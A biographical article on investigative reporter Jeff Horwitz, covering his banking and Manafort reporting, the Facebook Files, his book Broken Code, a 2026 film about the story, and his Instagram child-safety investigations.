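# Jeff Horwitz: the career of an investigative technology reporter

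## What did Jeff Horwitz report on before he covered Facebook?

Before he covered Facebook, Jeff Horwitz spent more than a decade reporting on other subjects, mostly banks and then the money around Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Horwitz is an American investigative reporter best known for his work on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. At the Wall Street Journal, he led the reporting on the Facebook Files, a 2021 series based on internal documents. It described how the company, then called Facebook, knew that its platforms were harming teenage girls and other users and failed to act. The series won a George Polk Award, a prize for investigative reporting, and a Gerald Loeb Award, a leading prize for business journalism, according to the OPC Foundation's *Jeff Horwitz joins Reuters in the new role of Tech Investigations Reporter*. He moved to Reuters in 2025 and shared a Pulitzer Prize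 in 2026.

### Education and first jobs

Horwitz graduated in 2003 from Pomona College, a small liberal arts college in California, and came to journalism through its student newspaper, The Student Life. He told Silverberg (2024), in *The Failures of Facebook*, that his first story covered professional bull riding in Anaheim and that he enjoyed having a press seat next to ESPN's. He began to feel like an investigative reporter when he wrote about the college. He broke a story on grade inflation, and in 2000 the paper covered a nasty fight over a union for dining hall workers, including what the student reporters saw as the college's attempts to break the union. He says Pomona "turned me on to questioning institutions."

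Roush (2013), in *Knight-Bagehot fellows named for 2013-14*, lists Horwitz's early jobs at the Washington City Paper, a weekly; the San Bernardino Sun, a daily in southern California; and Legal Times, a Washington paper for lawyers. Horwitz also freelanced in East Africa and wrote for Slate, the Washington Post and the Atlantic, among others. Roush gives no years for this work, but the staff jobs presumably fall between his graduation from Pomona and his time at Columbia University, where he took a master's degree in business journalism before American Banker hired him in 2009.

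In 2009, Horwitz won a scholarship from the Overseas Press Club (OPC) Foundation, which supports aspiring foreign correspondents, with an essay about beer deliveries in North Kivu, a province of eastern Congo with almost no passable roads. Development projects there kept collapsing, but the beer still arrived. Horwitz argued that this was because the makers of Turbo King, a local brand, had built an "organic network capable of adapting to the population they serve." The OPC Foundation (2009) noted that he planned to return to East Africa to cover emerging markets after a one-year business reporting fellowship. Instead, he joined American Banker, a trade newspaper for the banking industry, and stayed until 2013.

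### American Banker and force-placed insurance

The housing crash had left American banks with millions of troubled mortgages, and Horwitz wrote about the legal consequences. His best-documented investigation there concerned force-placed insurance, which few homeowners had heard of. A mortgage normally requires the borrower to keep the house insured, because the house is the lender's security. If the policy lapses, the servicer (the company that collects payments for the loan's owners) buys a replacement and bills the borrower. Horwitz (2010) reported in *Ties to Insurers Could Land Mortgage Servicers in More Trouble* that this replacement could cost ten times as much as an ordinary policy, and that the servicers who chose it often took a share of the price.

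Horwitz used a Florida lawsuit against the servicing arm of EverBank to trace where a borrower's insurance premium went. The servicer paid for the borrower's $4,000 policy from an escrow account, which held money for such bills. According to the complaint, the servicer let that policy lapse in error and replaced it with one costing more than $33,000. The premium went to a subsidiary of Assurant, one of the country's largest specialty insurers. In response to written questions, the subsidiary disclosed that it had immediately paid $7,100 of the premium as a "commission" to EverInsurance, an affiliate of the servicer.

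According to industry figures that Horwitz cited, servicers earned an average of $51 per loan the previous year. At that rate, the commission equaled about 140 years of earnings from servicing an ordinary loan. The servicer chose the policy and stood to gain from an expensive one, but the borrower owed the premium. If the borrower defaulted, the investors who owned the mortgage absorbed the premium by recovering less on the house.

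The borrower's lawyer, Jeffrey Golant, called the commissions "kickbacks," and his client alleged the wrongful lapse, but the case was still in litigation when the story ran. The payment was better established because the insurer had disclosed it. EverBank, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said securities rules prevented it from commenting.

Golant, who practiced alone in Pompano Beach, had an obvious interest in the story. He had become curious after the other side settled his first force-placed case quickly and confidentially, and he often took later ones on the understanding that clients paid only if he won. To show that the arrangement went beyond a few Florida disputes, Horwitz drew on

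- state court filings, in which borrowers complained of duplicate coverage and of policies backdated to cover months that had already passed;
- Assurant's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of public companies;
- letters in which JPMorgan Chase and SunTrust warned borrowers about the price;
- marketing material from a subsidiary of QBE, Assurant's main rival.

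Through the filings and letters, he found a second way that money returned to the banks. A JPMorgan Chase affiliate reinsured the policies, taking on part of the insurer's risk in return for part of the premium. This created a further conflict of interest, because a servicer should claim on the insurance for the investors' sake when a house is damaged, but a claim could reduce its own group's profits. Insurers also did back-office work for the servicers, including searching for homes whose coverage had lapsed. When Golant's first client had gone to the insurer's address to sort out her problem, people there told her they represented her servicer.

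The Mortgage Bankers Association, the industry's trade group, defended all of these practices. Vicki Vidal, a vice president, said that insurers commonly pay for referrals and that commissions did not raise what anyone paid: "The rate is separate from the commission." She added that state regulators could cap premiums and that a bank that reinsured a policy was being paid for taking on risk. Assurant said it complied with state regulation and believed its rates were among the industry's lowest. Horwitz acknowledged that investors' contracts usually require force-placing and that an owner in foreclosure is a worse risk, less likely to board up the windows before a hurricane. But he objected that servicers had little reason to shop for the cheapest adequate cover, although they could have done so. The association of state insurance regulators told him much the same.

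Assurant's shares fell 11% on November 10, 2010, and *Mortgage abuse story hammers Assurant* (Barr, 2010) linked the drop to the article. The unit that sold force-placed insurance had produced $811 million of the company's $879 million in profits over two years.

Officials took longer to act. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, began a review aimed at lowering the price of the insurance. Iowa's attorney general told Congress that a task force from all 50 states would also look into it. The claim that Horwitz's reporting spurred both comes from his employer, American Banker, in a notice about an award for the story, but the timing fits. In March 2012 Fannie Mae announced that it would arrange such coverage through an insurer it chose itself.

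New York's Department of Financial Services, the first agency with subpoena power to examine the market at length, held hearings that May. It said Chase had received $660 million in commissions and reinsurance payments from force-placed policies over five years. American Banker reported from the hearings that three quarters of the premiums on Chase's policies went back to the bank through its reinsurance affiliate. The department's staff estimated that $58 of every $100 became profit for the bank. A Chase executive replied that someone had to carry the risk and that customers would pay the same price either way. The department also accepted that the state was partly to blame, because its insurance regulators had not asked insurers to justify their rates for well over a decade.

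Horwitz's next major subject was credit card debt. He and Maria Aspan reported that banks and outside collectors were demanding billions of dollars from cardholders with faulty or missing records. He also documented robo-signing, in which employees sign legal papers in bulk without checking them, at JPMorgan Chase, which sold defaulted card debts to collectors. A Federal Trade Commission report later substantiated many of these concerns, according to American Banker. He and Victoria Finkle also examined payment protection plans, an add-on that earned banks more than a billion dollars a year and gave cardholders little in return. Capital One and Discover later reached multimillion-dollar settlements with the federal consumer finance regulator over how they marketed the plans.

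The Society of American Business Editors and Writers gave him awards three years in a row for this work, the first for the force-placed story. He was also a finalist for the 2012 Loeb Award for stories on how banks had used insurance to disguise billions of dollars in kickbacks during the housing boom (Roush, 2014, *AP hires biz reporter Horwitz for investigative team*).

### The Associated Press and Paul Manafort

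Horwitz returned to Columbia in 2013-14 on a Knight-Bagehot fellowship, a program for business journalists. In May 2014 the Associated Press (AP) hired him for its investigative team in Washington. His editors assigned him to cover Donald Trump in 2015 because he knew business and they assumed Trump's candidacy wouldn't last. Horwitz told Silverberg that the candidacy more or less took over his career at the AP.

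His main subject became Paul Manafort, who ran Trump's campaign in the summer of 2016 and had earlier advised Viktor Yanukovych, the pro-Russian president of Ukraine until 2014. On August 17, 2016, Horwitz and Desmond Butler reported, in a story that Lethbridge News Now carried as *AP Sources* (2016), that Manafort had helped Yanukovych's party secretly route at least $2.2 million to two Washington lobbying firms, the Podesta Group and Mercury. The money had come through a nonprofit in Brussels, and nobody had registered with the Justice Department, as American law requires of anyone who lobbies in the United States for a foreign party or leader.

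The people involved gave conflicting accounts. Tony Podesta said Manafort had no part in the project, but Vin Weber, the head of Mercury, remembered a conference call in which Manafort discussed it with both firms. The nonprofit's director said her group had hired the lobbyists on its own. Manafort's deputy, Rick Gates, said he and Manafort had only introduced the firms to the nonprofit and occasionally consulted with them, and that all of this was lawful.

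A day later, Horwitz and Chad Day, a colleague on the AP's Washington team, drew on emails to report in *Trump advisers waged covert influence campaign* that Manafort's firm had directly run the operation. In the emails, Gates told the lobbyists to set up meetings in Congress for Ukraine's foreign minister, to find out who was behind a rival lobbying effort, and to undercut American sympathy for Yulia Tymoshenko, Yanukovych's imprisoned opponent. Those instructions were hard to reconcile with a mere introduction. The evidence against Manafort personally was thinner. The emails gave no details of his role, according to the fuller text that MPR News carried under the same title (2016), and the claim that he had overseen the work came from current and former employees of the lobbying firms, some of them anonymous. Manafort had already denied involvement in "any payment plans."

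Manafort resigned on August 19, within hours of the second story. He was under other pressure too. *Trump's Campaign Chairman Paul Manafort Quits* (Smith, 2016) describes a wave of allegations. That same day, Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau released ledger entries that listed $12.7 million against Manafort's name, though it could not prove he had received the money. When an interviewer later asked Horwitz about the departure, he mentioned both the ledger and the lobbying.

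The 2017 story took longer. After the election, Horwitz and Day went back to old sources and looked for new ones, but found little for weeks, according to the Associated Press's own account. Then they obtained Manafort's confidential business records, including strategy memos and records of wire transfers, and checked them with people who knew his affairs. On March 22, 2017, they reported that in 2005 Manafort had pitched Oleg Deripaska, a Russian aluminum magnate close to Vladimir Putin, a plan to influence politics, business dealings and news coverage in the United States, Europe and the former Soviet republics. Manafort wrote that his model could "greatly benefit the Putin Government." A contract worth $10 million a year followed in 2006.

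The Associated Press acknowledged in its story that the records did not show how much of the plan Manafort carried out. Manafort confirmed that he had worked for Deripaska but denied that the work was pro-Russian. A representative of Deripaska described the contract as investment consulting. In a PBS News Hour interview that evening, Horwitz called the work historical and said that, as far as the AP knew, the two men no longer did business together.

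Deripaska sued for libel in May. He said the story was inaccurate and falsely accused him of criminal activity, according to the Associated Press' *Russian Magnate Sues AP Over Story on Trump Campaign Ties* (2017). Judge Ellen Segal Huvelle dismissed the case on October 17, 2017, and barred him from bringing it again. Her opinion in *Oleg V. Deripaska v. The Associated Press* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) rests on two independent grounds.

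The first was fault. Huvelle held that Deripaska was a public figure for this controversy because he had courted attention as an ally of the Russian state. He therefore had to allege facts suggesting "actual malice," which in American libel law means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. His complaint that the reporters had left out background on Ukrainian politics did not come close to meeting that standard.

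The second ground was that nothing in the article defamed Deripaska. Any suggestion of unregistered lobbying concerned Manafort. Huvelle found that even if the AP was wrong to say the contract served Russian interests, the claim would not be defamatory, because Deripaska openly associated himself with his government. The AP therefore won without any finding that its account of the contract was true. Deripaska's appeal ended that December in an agreed dismissal, recorded in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Oleg V. Deripaska, Appellant v. Associated Press, Appellee* (2017).

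In April 2018 Pearson and Horwitz reported that the National Enquirer's parent company had paid $30,000 to Dino Sajudin, a former doorman at a Trump building, for exclusive rights to a rumor that Trump had fathered a child with an employee. Sajudin would owe $1 million if he talked. The reporters confirmed the payment through the contract and interviews with dozens of current and former employees, while the company threatened legal action. They did not establish that the rumor was true. The woman denied an affair, according to TheWrap's *National Enquirer Paid $30,000 to Former Trump Doorman for 'Love Child' Story*, and a sister publication of the Enquirer said the tabloid had looked into the tip for four weeks and decided it was untrue.

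That October the Knight-Bagehot program gave Horwitz its Christopher J. Welles Memorial Prize for the Manafort reporting. Its board credited the AP with first reporting that Manafort had overseen an illegal covert lobbying campaign, and with setting the stage for the later tax fraud and foreign agent cases against him. Roush (2018) wrote in *AP reporter Horwitz wins Welles award* that documents from Manafort's trial further supported the AP stories. By then Horwitz had grown disillusioned with political news. In January 2019 the Wall Street Journal hired him to cover Facebook from San Francisco (Roush, 2019, *WSJ hires AP reporter Horwitz to cover Facebook*).

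## How did he come to cover Facebook and publish the Facebook Files?

Horwitz turned to Facebook because he had stopped believing that political reporting reached anyone whose mind it might change, and he wanted to understand the platforms that now carried so much of the news. After he had been on the job for nearly two years, Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, answered a message he had sent her. The internal documents she copied became the basis of the Facebook Files.

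### From politics to Facebook

Horwitz had spent years at the Associated Press doing painstaking work with financial records. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Broken Code*, an interview about his later book of the same name, that stories either circulated within one partisan camp or got no attention. Even cable television seemed to follow whatever was going viral on Twitter. He gave Silverberg a similar reason for moving to cover Facebook, saying that if the old news system was permanently broken, he wanted to know what would replace it.

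Brad Reagan hired him for the Journal, and Horwitz started at the end of February 2019. He had never covered technology and says he would not have hired himself. He spent the first year on basic questions, such as what Russian operatives had done on Facebook in 2016, and whether Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, had achieved anything or only sold a service that didn't work.

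When Horwitz asked Facebook in 2019 to explain how its recommendation system chose what to push into people's feeds, the company answered "Absolutely not," according to Harvard Magazine. So he looked for people who had worked there. One was Dylan Moses, who had just left the company after dealing with hate speech and terrorism on its trust and safety team.

Horwitz was already reporting information from inside Facebook before Haugen became his source. In May 2020, he and Deepa Seetharaman reported that Facebook's researchers had warned executives that its algorithms contributed to division, and that the executives had largely shelved the proposed remedies. According to an internal presentation from 2016, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools.

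In August, Newley Purnell and Horwitz reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's top policy executive in India, had opposed applying the company's hate-speech rules to T. Raja Singh, a politician from the governing party who had said Rohingya Muslim immigrants should be shot. Das had told staff that punishing the party's politicians would hurt Facebook's business in India. Facebook acknowledged that she had raised political concerns but said they were not the only factor in its decision. It banned Singh the following month.

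### How the documents left Facebook

Around the 2020 election, Horwitz wanted more sources who knew how Facebook was managing content, so he tried what he called "the old LinkedIn spamming approach to source building." He told Stelter in *How a LinkedIn message paved the way for 'The Facebook Files'* that nobody replied for a month. In December, Facebook dissolved its civic integrity team, which worked on election interference and misinformation. Haugen, who had joined in 2019 to work on civic misinformation, wrote back that same day.

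Haugen explained the timing two years later in a public conversation with Horwitz, which Hendrix (2022) transcribed in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect One Year*. She said that an organization that wants to change has to protect the people leading the change, and that Facebook had just broken up that group. She concluded that the company needed outside help.

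Horwitz and Haugen met in early December on a hiking trail in the Oakland hills, where each tried to work out what the other wanted. "She vetted the hell out of me," Horwitz told Stelter. Haugen had read his coverage of India and shared his concern about violence there. She told Ben Smith of the New York Times that she had "auditioned" Horwitz and found him less sensationalistic than other reporters she could have chosen. She took the pseudonym "Sean," after a friend who had recently died, and Horwitz began telling his editors what "Sean" knew.

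Horwitz saw no sign yet of a "massive document offload," he said in The Daily Beast's *How WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Got the Facebook Whistleblower to Talk*. For months Haugen was hard to reach, which frustrated him. She had moved to a threat intelligence team staffed partly by former FBI agents, and each time she messaged him she wondered whether someone was listening. She also worried that a foreign government might have compromised her phone and would expose her to Facebook just to cause trouble.

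Haugen had moved to Puerto Rico for her health, and in the spring of 2021 she learned that Facebook employees could not live in an American territory. She had about a month to return or quit, so she and Horwitz had to work quickly. He flew out, planning a short visit, but stayed while she searched Facebook's internal systems for material far outside her own job, including a slideshow that Instagram's leaders had prepared for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Almost every morning, she expected Facebook to catch her. Once, when the internet went down briefly, she thought she had been caught. She left the company in May, and both were baffled that it had not noticed.

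Horwitz could not ask Haugen to take anything, because the Journal would have considered that improper, and he could not promise that she would be safe. But he repeatedly asked her what the public would need to understand, and he told her on stage in 2022, "I was pushing you." Haugen welcomed this, and said his questions had shown her what an outsider would not find obvious. The collection therefore reflects what interested both of them, and neither has presented it as a neutral sample of Facebook's files.

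Accounts of the collection's size differ. Horwitz told Hendrix in 2023 that he had "north of 20,000 pages," and Smith also gave a figure of tens of thousands of pages. Harvard Magazine describes screenshots of more than 20,000 documents, most of them from Haugen. Pages are more likely the correct unit, since Horwitz used it himself and a single presentation or research note can fill many screenshots. If so, there were far fewer than 20,000 separate documents.

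### What the series reported

Horwitz had told Haugen that the Journal would start publishing within about six weeks, but it took four months. The first story appeared on September 13, 2021, and by November the series had 14 parts.

Horwitz wrote the opening story, on a program called XCheck (short for "cross-check"). Facebook's ordinary moderation made too many mistakes for the company to risk using it on people who could embarrass Facebook, so XCheck handled them separately. The program's users included politicians, journalists, athletes and a celebrity dog, Doug the Pug. Horwitz said in NPR's *'The Wall Street Journal' Takes A Deep Dive Into The Facebook Files* that about 5.8 million of Facebook's nearly three billion users were in the program, and that some of them were exempt from every rule.

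Horwitz described the XCheck program in Fresh Air's *What Leaked Internal Documents Reveal About The Damage Facebook Has Caused*. By Facebook's own analysis, delays in removing posts by users in the program had led to 16.4 billion views of material that broke its rules. In 2019 the Brazilian soccer player Neymar was accused of rape, which he denied and which never led to charges. He responded by posting his messages with the woman, including her name and nude photographs. Facebook's rules called for it to delete the post immediately and close his account. Because of XCheck, the post stayed up for 36 hours and was viewed 56 million times, and senior executives then let Neymar keep his account. An internal review that year found that almost any employee could add names to the program and that Facebook could not defend it publicly.

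The program also put Facebook at odds with its Oversight Board, the panel it had spent $130 million to create as an outside check on its content decisions. While reviewing Donald Trump's suspension, the board asked for data about XCheck. Facebook replied that it had none, but Horwitz had seen internal dashboards that tracked the program. This is among the best-supported findings in the series because it rests on comparing a specific company statement with the company's own records.

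Keach Hagey and Horwitz wrote about a change Facebook made to its news feed in 2018. Facebook said it wanted to encourage "meaningful social interactions" rather than passive scrolling, and it also needed to reverse a decline in commenting. Under the new formula, a reshare or a reply could count up to 30 times as much as a like, a comment 15 times and an emoji reaction five times, according to NPR's *Aaron Sorkin warns of Facebook's recklessness in 'The Social Reckoning'* (2026). Posts that started fights did well, and Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that it was pushing publishers toward worse material. Political parties told the company they had changed some of their positions to suit the algorithm.

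The internal research found that the change rewarded anger, as publishers and parties had complained. The research is stronger evidence than their complaints, because they had reason to blame Facebook for their own choices. Researchers proposed corrections, but Zuckerberg and others resisted any that would reduce engagement. Facebook said it had made some changes and accepted that incendiary posts had benefited, but argued that every ranking system has drawbacks.

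Justin Scheck, Purnell and Horwitz covered poorer countries, which supplied most of Facebook's growth and received little of its spending on safety. Facebook knew that traffickers used its platforms to recruit women from the Philippines and Africa for domestic work in the Gulf states, where employers could resell them without their consent. Until 2019 it allowed such sales if they went through a physical agency. It acted quickly only when Apple threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram from its App Store. Within days Facebook took down content in bulk, but the trade returned once the threat had passed. In another story, Sam Schechner, Horwitz and Emily Glazer reported that a few dedicated activists flooded the comments under vaccine posts from bodies such as UNICEF, undermining a campaign that Zuckerberg had made a priority.

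### The dispute over Instagram and teenage girls

The most disputed story, by Georgia Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, appeared on September 14 under a headline saying that Facebook "knows" Instagram is toxic for teen girls. It drew on surveys and interviews in which the company's researchers asked teenagers how the app affected them. One slide for executives read "we make body image issues worse" for one in three teen girls. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 6% of American users and 13% of British users traced them to Instagram. Facebook had publicly called the effects small and the research inconclusive.

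Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, replied on September 26. She said that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who had already reported problems with body image, and that some of the research had involved just 40 teenagers. On 11 of the 12 issues in the surveys, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Facebook also objected that the research was never designed to establish cause and effect.

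Raychoudhury was right that the figure covered only girls who dislike their bodies, and a third of them is far fewer than a third of all girls. However, Facebook's own slide left out that qualification. The objection about cause is also sound. A survey can show that many girls blame Instagram for feeling worse, but not how they would have felt without it. A girl who is already unhappy with her body may seek out the pictures that upset her.

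At Harvard that November, Horwitz said of the company's complaint, "And they are totally correct," according to the Harvard Gazette's *Exploring the dark, puzzling inner workings of Facebook*. But he added that the research was still the company's "best understanding of reality." The word "knows" in the headline is too strong for what the surveys could establish. His answer supports the narrower, accurate claim that Facebook's researchers told executives that Instagram was harming some vulnerable girls, while the company played down the issue in public.

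Facebook was also unusually well placed to find out more. Horwitz told Hendrix that the company's data scientists could change the product for a tenth of a percent of a country's users and watch the effect on 50,000 people. An experiment on teenagers' mental health would have raised ethical problems, but without better evidence Facebook had no firm basis for its reassurances either.

Facebook also responded in more general terms. Nick Clegg, its vice president of global affairs, accused the Journal of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to the company's leaders. Horwitz answered that former employees who had done the work were publicly backing the stories. Zuckerberg told investors that the coverage was a coordinated effort to use leaked documents selectively (Cremona, 2026, *The Bear star explains which aspect of The Social Reckoning true story*). The material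 was selective, and the Journal chose not to publish the documents in full, although Haugen had given permission. But reporters from competing organizations soon read redacted copies, which made it easier to check any one newsroom's interpretation.

### Haugen goes public

Haugen decided only in August to reveal her name. Her lawyers had warned that Facebook would identify her as soon as the Journal asked it for comment, and she preferred to introduce herself. She had also given the Securities and Exchange Commission thousands of pages, perhaps tens of thousands, according to Fortune (2021). She appeared on the CBS program 60 Minutes on October 3 and testified before a Senate subcommittee two days later. Facebook said her testimony "just doesn't reflect the company we know."

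By then Haugen's relations with the Journal were strained. 60 Minutes had published her letters to the commission, which overlapped with stories Horwitz was still preparing, and he worried that some of the people around her were not protecting her properly. Haugen thought the Journal should have written more about countries where English is not the main language. On October 7, her communications firm invited Horwitz and two editors to a video call, where she offered the documents to a group that grew to include 17 other American news outlets. "This is a little awkward," said Jason Dean, one of the editors. The Journal's team left before the call ended.

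The firm's founder, Bill Burton, had worked for Barack Obama, and the Journal's own editorial page cited this when it accused Haugen of wanting to censor political speech. Her lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, said he did not bring Burton in until September, after the Journal's reporting was underway. Horwitz told Smith he had seen "zero evidence whatsoever" that anyone else was behind her.

The Polk and Loeb awards followed in 2022. Porchlight Books' *Jeff Horwitz* says the Polk was for business reporting and the Loeb for beat reporting. The political results of the series disappointed Horwitz. At Harvard in 2024, he said it was deeply depressing that Facebook had been "publicly shellacked" and then nothing had happened. But it did become easier for him to approach former employees, who had long kept quiet because of their nondisclosure agreements. He could now call them and say he had already seen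 what they wrote.

### *The Social Reckoning*

*The Social Reckoning*, a film based on the story, opened in October 2026. Aaron Sorkin wrote and directed it as a companion to *The Social Network*, his 2010 film about Facebook's founding. Jeremy Allen White plays Horwitz, Mikey Madison plays Haugen and Jeremy Strong plays Zuckerberg. Sorkin drew partly on Horwitz's book, but NPR calls the film "biographical fiction." Meta declined to comment on it.

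Horwitz is a central character in the film. Williams (2026), in the review *The Social Reckoning*, calls it an outsider's story focused on him, in contrast to the first film's insider view. But Turner (2026), in *Off the Mark*, wanted to see more of the actual reporting, such as searching for sources and reading documents.

The film also departs from the record. The synopsis on the official site of *The Social Reckoning* says Haugen "enlists the help of" Horwitz, although he wrote to her first. The last scene recreates the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, which actually happened about a month after the two met and nine months before Haugen testified. Starner (2026), in *The Social Reckoning's Most Controversial Scene Might Be The Worst Of 2026*, found the scene crude. Sorkin told NPR that Facebook changed its ranking formula in 2018 knowing that people mostly reshare what makes them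 angry. In Horwitz's milder account, Facebook discovered the effect later and then would not give up the engagement.

The film opened to about $8.4 million worldwide and had cost around $30 million to make, according to The Washington Times (2026).

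## What did he argue and report about Meta in his last years at the Journal?

After the Facebook Files, Horwitz turned the leaked documents into a book. *Broken Code* argues that Facebook's integrity staff worked out why its platforms did harm and how to reduce it, but that its leaders rejected most of the fixes because they would reduce engagement. For much of his later reporting at the Journal, he and his colleagues used test accounts to see what Instagram recommended to adults who followed children, and how Meta's AI chatbots behaved with users who said they were minors.

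### *Broken Code*

Roush reported Horwitz's book contract with Doubleday in *WSJ reporter Horwitz to write book on Facebook*, soon after the series appeared. Horwitz planned to go on leave after the end of 2021, and the book came out in November 2023. His copies of the documents were unredacted, so he could contact the people who had done the research, much of it outside Haugen's field. He told Hendrix that he wanted to explain how this "bizarre unique body of knowledge" had come to exist.

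Horwitz said one of his new findings was that, after the 2020 election was called, Zuckerberg ordered staff to leave alone the groups that denied the result and to stop studying them. Samidh Chakrabarti, who ran the civic integrity team, wrote in a memo to the personnel department that Guy Rosen, the head of integrity, had told him the reason was that monitoring the groups would put pressure on Facebook to act.

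Horwitz was also struck by how late Facebook began checking whether its growth experiments increased hate speech. The company introduced its first automated check in late 2019, and staff then realized that six months of growth work had been undoing their improvements to ranking.

Two findings in the book show how the pursuit of growth rewarded a small number of very active users. In the first, a data scientist on the team responsible for maximizing new friendships warned colleagues that about half of all friend requests came from people who sent more than 100 a day. The team had been building tools to push people who already sent 50 a day to send even more, because that was much easier than persuading everyone else to make friends, and the results looked like success on a chart of new connections.

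Horwitz took the figure as proof of spam. The data scientist's colleagues asked for evidence that it was a problem and suggested that people in developing countries might have a different idea of friendship. The count alone couldn't show who was right, but Facebook could have checked whether recipients accepted, ignored or blocked the requests.

The second finding was that one user had sent 400,000 invitations in six months, about 2,200 a day, to groups devoted to QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy movement. Horwitz said that Facebook had long resisted limits on heavy use, so someone who wrote 100 comments had 100 times the influence of someone who wrote one. A daily cap on invitations would have stopped this user without Facebook having to judge QAnon's beliefs.

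Facebook's staff proposed a remedy of this kind. Barrett (2024), in *A Gumshoe Reporter's Revealing Behind-the-Scenes Look at Facebook*, recounts the book's account of "Sparing Sharing," a 2017 plan to reduce the spread of posts that were unusually popular with hyperactive users. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief Washington lobbyist, objected that it would hurt conservative publishers and activists most. Zuckerberg listened for ten minutes, approved the plan but cut its weight by 80%, and told the staff not to bring him anything like it again.

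This example only partly fits the book's argument because Kaplan's objection was political. Horwitz described the trade-off with engagement more directly at Harvard in 2024, when he said that giving up 0.1% of daily use for a 30% cut in misinformation was "dead on arrival" and that Facebook had repeatedly made such choices, according to Harvard Magazine. Facebook's leaders did sometimes relent. By the fall of 2020, Rosen and others were hurriedly cleaning up the platform's groups, although Zuckerberg had worried that spring about removing too many.

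Meta contested Horwitz's characterizations, and he included its objections in the book. One concerned an essay in which Nick Clegg argued that social media was not clearly driving polarization. Clegg pointed out that polarization had risen most among older people, who use social media least. Facebook's researchers had warned him against this argument in 2020, because older users were consuming far more false information despite spending less time on the platform. Meta told Horwitz that the essay's proper lesson was that "research on the topic is mixed." That may be true of the research overall, but it doesn't address the researchers' warning.

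Reviews were largely favorable. Barrett, who had studied social media and polarization at New York University, called the book "the best kind of traditional gumshoe journalism." He mainly criticized Horwitz for not examining Meta's decision to outsource most content moderation to cheaper companies. Publishers Weekly found the case against Facebook's pursuit of growth convincing. Matt Perault, a former Meta employee, debated the findings with Horwitz on a Lawfare podcast, *Jeff Horwitz on Broken Code and Reporting on Facebook*.

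### His views on Zuckerberg, recommendations and children

"Everything flows from Mark," Horwitz told Silverberg. He considered Zuckerberg unusual because the founders of other large technology companies had stepped back or taken up side projects. But he thought Zuckerberg had no desire to control speech and found the subject boring and depressing. Horwitz also had some sympathy for the company's early mistakes and told Hendrix that a more careful competitor would not have won the market.

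Horwitz was less forgiving of what Meta did later. In *The ins and outs of reporting on Facebook* (Jamali, 2024), he said that many supposedly intractable problems of social media were "eminently solvable," or that companies could at least greatly reduce them. Meta was cutting back on safety while running a 40% operating margin.

Zuckerberg's 2019 speech at Georgetown University changed how Horwitz thought about recommendations. Tens of thousands of Facebook users commented on it, and many heckled. But when Horwitz looked at the comments Facebook displayed, he found only ones with words such as "thank you," "love" and "congratulations." He decided that reporters had paid too much attention to what Facebook removed and too little to what it amplified. The reshare button also amplified posts, and Facebook's own research found that the more often people reshared a post, the less likely it was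 to be true.

Horwitz advised friends to limit their children's use of social media. He objected to Meta's assumption that if people used a product more, it must be good for them. At Harvard, he said child safety was "a better hill to fight on" than misinformation. Restricting anti-vaccine activists raises free speech questions, but he saw none in restricting men who build large followings with stolen pictures of little girls.

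### "The Dark Side of Meta's Algorithms"

By then Horwitz had been reporting on child safety for months. Meta had started to restrict employees' access to internal research before the Facebook Files, and he told Jamali that it had since tightened the rules. He could use test accounts to examine the platforms from outside.

*Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network* (Horwitz and Blunt, 2023), published on June 7, reported that Instagram's recommendations connected buyers and sellers of sexual material involving children. Horwitz and his Journal colleague Katherine Blunt worked with the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Rescue Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. When researchers' test accounts viewed a single account in the network, Instagram immediately suggested apparent sellers and buyers. After a test account followed a handful of these suggestions, similar material flooded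 its recommendations.

Instagram's system based its recommendations mainly on patterns of behavior, so it did not need to identify what the accounts were about. This method works best for small communities with a narrow shared interest.

The Journal gave Stanford researchers a list of suspicious terms and hashtags, according to Stanford Law School's *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media*. The researchers built their own tools and gathered public data about the accounts. They found 405 Instagram accounts, purportedly run by minors, that offered self-generated sexual abuse material, compared with 128 on Twitter. Some may have belonged to impostors or scammers, but David Thiel, one of the researchers, thought most of the network consisted of children between 12 and 17. Stanford's evidence therefore depended partly on the Journal's work, but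 not on the newspaper's test accounts.

Meta acknowledged that a software fault had kept it from processing a substantial share of user reports and that moderators had not applied the rules properly. The company set up a task force, blocked thousands of hashtags and said it had removed 27 networks in two years. It also said that fewer than one in 10,000 posts viewed contained child exploitation.

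Alex Stamos, who led the Stanford group and had been Meta's chief security officer until 2018, thought this was the wrong measure. He argued that an average across all users can show how often people come across hate speech they don't want to see, but these buyers and sellers were looking for each other. The figure was not especially reassuring either, because at a rate of one in 10,000, someone who views 1,000 posts a week would see such a post about every ten weeks.

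A second investigation that November examined Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos. The Journal had noticed that many adult men followed young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other child influencers. Its reporters set up adult accounts on new devices and followed only such children. Instagram showed these accounts sexual videos of adults and sexualized footage of children, alongside ads for large brands and for the Journal itself, according to Fox Business' *Instagram’s algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children*. The recommendations got worse when the accounts also followed some of the children's adult followers.

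Meta called the tests a "manufactured experience" that did not represent what billions of users see. They were unrepresentative, since most people do not follow only child gymnasts, but the reporters had copied a pattern they had seen among real users, and Instagram chose the videos. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection ran similar tests and got similar results. Match, which owns Tinder, stopped advertising on Reels, and Bumble suspended its ads on all of Meta's platforms.

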